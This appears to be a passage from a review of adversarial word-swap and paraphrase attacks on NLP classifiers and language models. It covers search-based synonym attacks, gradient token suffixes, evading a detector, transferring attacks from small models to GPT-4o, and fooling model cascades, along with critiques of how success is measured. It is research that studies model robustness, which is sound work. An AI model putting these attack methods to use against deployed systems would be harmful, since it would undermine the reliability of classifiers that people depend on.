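A Gemma model produced three changes to the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent". It replaced "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused", and "discontent" with "unease". The search can test each change alone or combine them, which gives seven versions. Two of the changes replace several words at once, so an attack that swaps single words could not make them in one step.

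TREPAT did better than the other attacks under the query limit, especially on news articles. The success score multiplies three numbers: whether the label changed (0 or 1), similarity in meaning, and similarity in spelling. If two successful versions of a text both score 0.9 for meaning, but one scores 0.95 for spelling and the other 0.6, their totals are 0.86 and 0.54. The score thus penalises free paraphrases even when they preserve the meaning, which makes TREPAT's lead more impressive.

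*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) rewrites whole sentences. It argues that swapping single words isn't enough against a system that retrieves documents and then draws a conclusion from them, because the attack has to disrupt both stages.

A simpler use of language models is to ask them for synonyms. Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025), in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, used three standard tools for explaining predictions to find the most influential words in a text, then asked small language models to replace each one with a synonym that fits the sentence. The attack targeted BERT and two models of similar size, not large language models.

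They propose a score that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) when the attack changes more words. If $r$ is the geometric mean of the share of words changed, and the logarithm in their formula is natural, the score simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ASM} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1 + r}$$

The penalty is mild, since changing every word would only halve the score. LIME, the best explanation tool, averaged a score of 0.111, so its average success rate was between 11% and 22%.

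The most successful source of synonyms was one of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models don't necessarily make better attackers. But the texts altered with its synonyms had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.828, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had the lowest attack score and the highest similarity, 0.872. The small model may have succeeded more often because its synonyms were less close in meaning to the original words.

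### Counting only real successes

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tried to correct success rates for such flaws. They fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and attacked them with five methods, including TextFooler. In their measure, an attack on a text succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

- The model's prediction changes from right to wrong.
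- The correct label is still the original one.
- A detector doesn't recognise the text as altered.

The detector was a BERT classifier trained on ordinary texts and TextFooler's versions of them. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary examples from MNLI, an entailment task, and 0.8% of AG News items. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

The correction lowered TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI from 94.9% to 6%. It also lowered the success rates of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on AG News.

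The 6% depends on the detector, so it is not a measure of GPT-2 XL's own robustness. TextFooler changed the correct label in about 40% of the MNLI examples, on average across the 19 models. If that holds for GPT-2 XL, at least 55% of the examples still fooled it and kept their correct label. Most of the remaining fall, from 55% to 6%, must then be due to the detector, which had been trained on TextFooler. An attacker who could query the detector would also look for swaps that get past it. BAE, which picks words that fit the context, often evaded the detector without searching for such swaps.

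The 40% figure is uncertain. In the test by Jin and colleagues, people gave the original and altered versions of an entailment example the same label 85% of the time. GPT-4 was probably wrong about some of the labels it marked as changed, but even a 15% rate of changed labels is enough to distort a comparison between models.

### Random changes to open questions

In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions such as "What is the meaning of Veronica in English?" Such questions have no fixed set of labels, so the researchers scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to rate how helpful an answer is. They altered 10%, 20% or 33% of each of 1,000 questions by substituting synonyms, moving words or misspelling them. They chose the changes at random instead of searching for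 damaging ones.

The table gives the average scores for unaltered questions and for those with the heaviest changes. The last column gives the average percentage drop in score across all nine combinations of method and amount. Alpaca is a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and Beaver is a version of Alpaca trained further on human feedback.

| Model | Unaltered | 33% synonyms | 33% misspelling | Average fall |
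|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 22.6 | 22.0 | 15.7 | 7.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 37.2 | 35.2 | 27.7 | 7.8% |
| Beaver 7B | 43.2 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 11.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 48.5 | 44.6 | 4.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 60.8 | 59.3 | 48.2 | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 62.5 | 60.9 | 45.5 | 6.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 63.6 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 5.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness tends to decrease with fine-tuning, and they kept this conclusion in the 2025 journal version. The evidence from word swaps is mixed. Synonym swaps lowered scores by 0.6 points for Llama, 2.0 for Alpaca and 2.9 for Beaver, which fits the claim. But they lowered Llama 2's score by 1.7 points and that of its fine-tuned chat version of the same size by only 1.5. The chat version has a larger average drop than Llama 2 mainly because of misspellings.

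Percentage drops in score are also a poor measure here. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, so adding 20 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but it would shrink the drop synonyms cause in Beaver's score from 6.7% to 4.6%. A model that gives poor answers also has less room to get worse. Even with a third of the question misspelt, Beaver scored higher than Llama did on unaltered questions.

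The reward model may cause part of the drop in score, since it scores the answer together with the altered question. In one example, the attack replaced "of" with "that", which isn't a synonym, and the question became "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" Beaver still answered, as before, that Veronica is a female name of Latin origin meaning "true image", but the score dropped from 42.3 to 31.9. A cleaner test would have the reward model score both answers with the original question.

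### Average damage and worst cases

Random synonyms did little harm to the answers of any of these models, while the searches by Guo and colleagues changed most labels. Part of the contrast comes from the different tasks, but searching alone can make a large difference. If a random set of swaps changes a model's answer with probability $q$, an attacker who tries $N$ independent sets succeeds with probability

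$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

For $q = 2\%$ and $N = 100$, this is 87%. A crude search could therefore succeed against a model that withstands 98% of random changes.

The formula assumes that all texts are equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half of all random changes work for each of 4% of the texts, and none work for the others. The average success rate is still 2%, but the attacker can't succeed on more than 4% of the texts, however many changes they try. The average alone can't distinguish these two cases. The same limitation applies to the random changes that Chan and colleagues made for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and to the rare words in *FreqBLiMP*. To show how vulnerable a model is, a researcher has to report, for each text, whether any of the tested changes worked.

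### Does scale help?

In the test by Wang and colleagues, the average loss for Llama 2 Chat showed no clear trend with model size. It was 5.4% at 7 billion parameters, 6.3% at 13 billion and 5.0% at 70 billion. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, examined many more sizes and used a worst-case search. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on several classification tasks, including recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

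Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and improves them one at a time, using the gradient much as HotFlip does. All the original words stay in place, so the correct label is less likely to change than in a word-swap attack.

Larger Pythia models were much more robust on film reviews. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size also seemed to help Qwen2.5 on film reviews, but not on spam. Accuracy without an attack may explain some of the difference between the tasks. On film reviews, it rose from 86% to 96% as Pythia models got larger, but the smallest model already classified 98% of the emails correctly, so a larger one had little left to learn from the training examples.

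Howe and colleagues found that attack success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, even against models they had trained on attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer of these texts to become robust, but more computing power overall. Doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computing power favored the attacker. This effect shrank as the models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

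These experiments may not predict how scale affects word swaps. Extra tokens at the end of a text add misleading evidence, but a swap can also remove the evidence for the correct answer. No model, however large, could recover "dull" from "The film was banana". However, Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models were somewhat more robust to a word-substitution attack.

### From small models to large ones

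An attacker who can make only a few queries to a large model could attack a small model on their own computer and submit the resulting text to the large one. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that the text that fools the small model also fools the large one.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on how word swaps affect large language models, although they collected it to check whether their altered texts kept the correct label. They had GPT-4o label altered texts that had fooled BERT, and they asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label.

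| Attack on BERT | Short film reviews: GPT-4o | Short film reviews: people | Long film reviews: GPT-4o | Long film reviews: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Every text given to GPT-4o had already fooled BERT. About a third of the short reviews also changed GPT-4o's answer. Human volunteers departed from the original label about as often, with differences of at most 4.2 points, so many of the attacks that seemed to transfer to GPT-4o had probably changed the review's correct label. The comparison is approximate because the texts for GPT-4o came from attacks with a smaller query budget. Similar totals also don't prove that GPT-4o and the volunteers disagreed with the original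 label on the same texts.

Attacking GPT-4o directly worked far better than reusing texts that LBA had made against BERT. On Yelp, GPT-4o mislabeled 5.3% of the reused texts, compared with 1.6% of unaltered reviews. The direct attack succeeded on 50.7% of texts, but it changed 22% of the words, and nobody checked whether the original labels still fit those texts.

An attack on a model cascade doesn't always have to transfer to the large model. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and the question goes to a larger one only if a decision module rates that answer as doubtful, so fooling the small model and the module can be enough. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) showed this with added text instead of swapped words.
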